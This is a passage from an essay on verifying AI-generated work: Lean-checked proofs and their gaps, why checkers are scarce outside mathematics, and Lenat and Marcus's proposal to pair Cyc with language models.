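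Mathematics without such a check is more exposed to errors. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, examines 722 papers that OpenAI released in October. Three of them were retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code. But Lean code doesn't guarantee that a paper's main result has been checked. A Mastodon post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the blog's finding that, for about 38 of 290 theorems, the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

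A checked proof can also leave people without an explanation. MYCIN could print the rule behind each conclusion for a physician to read. The Riemann proof also consists entirely of explicit steps, but nobody can read all 17 million lines. Rubinstein's guide to the argument, written with the help of three AI systems, was 265 pages long in late November and still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

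### Where no such checker exists

Lean could settle the matter because mathematicians had already stated the hypothesis exactly and agreed on the axioms. Few questions outside mathematics meet both conditions. Programming comes fairly close, since a computer can run the code, but ordinary tests, like the rules in expert systems, cover only the cases that somebody thought of.

In other tasks, only part of an answer can be checked. A program can confirm that a cited paper exists, but somebody still has to read it to judge whether it supports the claim. A birthday is easy to check, but only if there is a reliable record of it.

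Medical advice is even harder to check. To reject MYCIN's treatment for cholera, a checker would have needed to know that the patient was losing fluid and how quickly this kills, and nobody has a complete list of such facts. Forecasts can be checked only after the event. Competent people may disagree about what counts as a correct summary of a contract or correct advice on a family quarrel. A second language model can still catch many mistakes in such work, but it may be prone to the same errors as the first.

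### Joining Cyc to a language model

In 2023, Lenat and Marcus proposed joining language models to Cyc, a hand-written store of common sense, to build something like a checker for everyday claims. Cyc's formal language, CycL, can represent statements about beliefs, hopes and other statements, but general reasoning in such a language is extremely slow. Cyc's all-purpose theorem prover timed out on more than a million queries in a row, so the staff turned it off and relied on over 1,100 specialised reasoning programs.

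Lenat and Marcus suggested five ways to combine the two:

- Cyc could look for arguments against what the language model has written, and so catch falsehoods.
- It could generate millions or billions of commonsense statements as training text. Hardly anyone writes that people believe cats can breathe, so a model has little chance to read it.
- The language model could translate English into CycL, which would make it much cheaper to add knowledge to Cyc.
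- Cyc could work out new consequences of a conversation and pass them to the language model.
- It could supply a chain of reasons, with sources, for conclusions that need an explanation.

They had some experience with the last of these, though not with a language model. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc took statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases, many of them spurious, and searched for a causal chain that could explain each one. A chain from a mutation to early osteoporosis might also predict slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could then look for in patients' records.

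Lenat and Marcus's proposal addresses a real weakness, but they reported no test of the combined system. Cyc would be a much weaker checker than Lean because most of its rules are true only by default. From the rules that people love their children and smile when they are happy, Cyc can infer that a father watching his daughter's first steps is smiling, but he might be crying. If each of ten steps holds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten hold only about 60% of the time. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that long chains can lead to errors.

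Cyc's limited coverage is another problem. Cyc might have caught ChatGPT's mistake about whether Romeo dies, since someone who commits suicide is dead. But it would have no argument for or against an obscure person's birthday, and the rare facts that language models most often invent are mainly like that. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) agrees with Lenat and Marcus's diagnosis but uses a different commonsense reasoner, noting that Cyc is complex and proprietary and has had a lukewarm reception elsewhere.

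Using language models to translate English into formal language is the idea that has held up best. When Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris into CycL, the result looked impressive, but they noticed that it represented the date as the thing that touched the object. Claude has since written millions of lines of valid Lean, so producing valid formal language is no longer the main obstacle. It is still hard to be sure that a formal sentence means the same as the English one. Experts had carefully vetted a single formal statement for the Riemann hypothesis, but a system for everyday questions would need a faithful translation of almost every sentence it was given.
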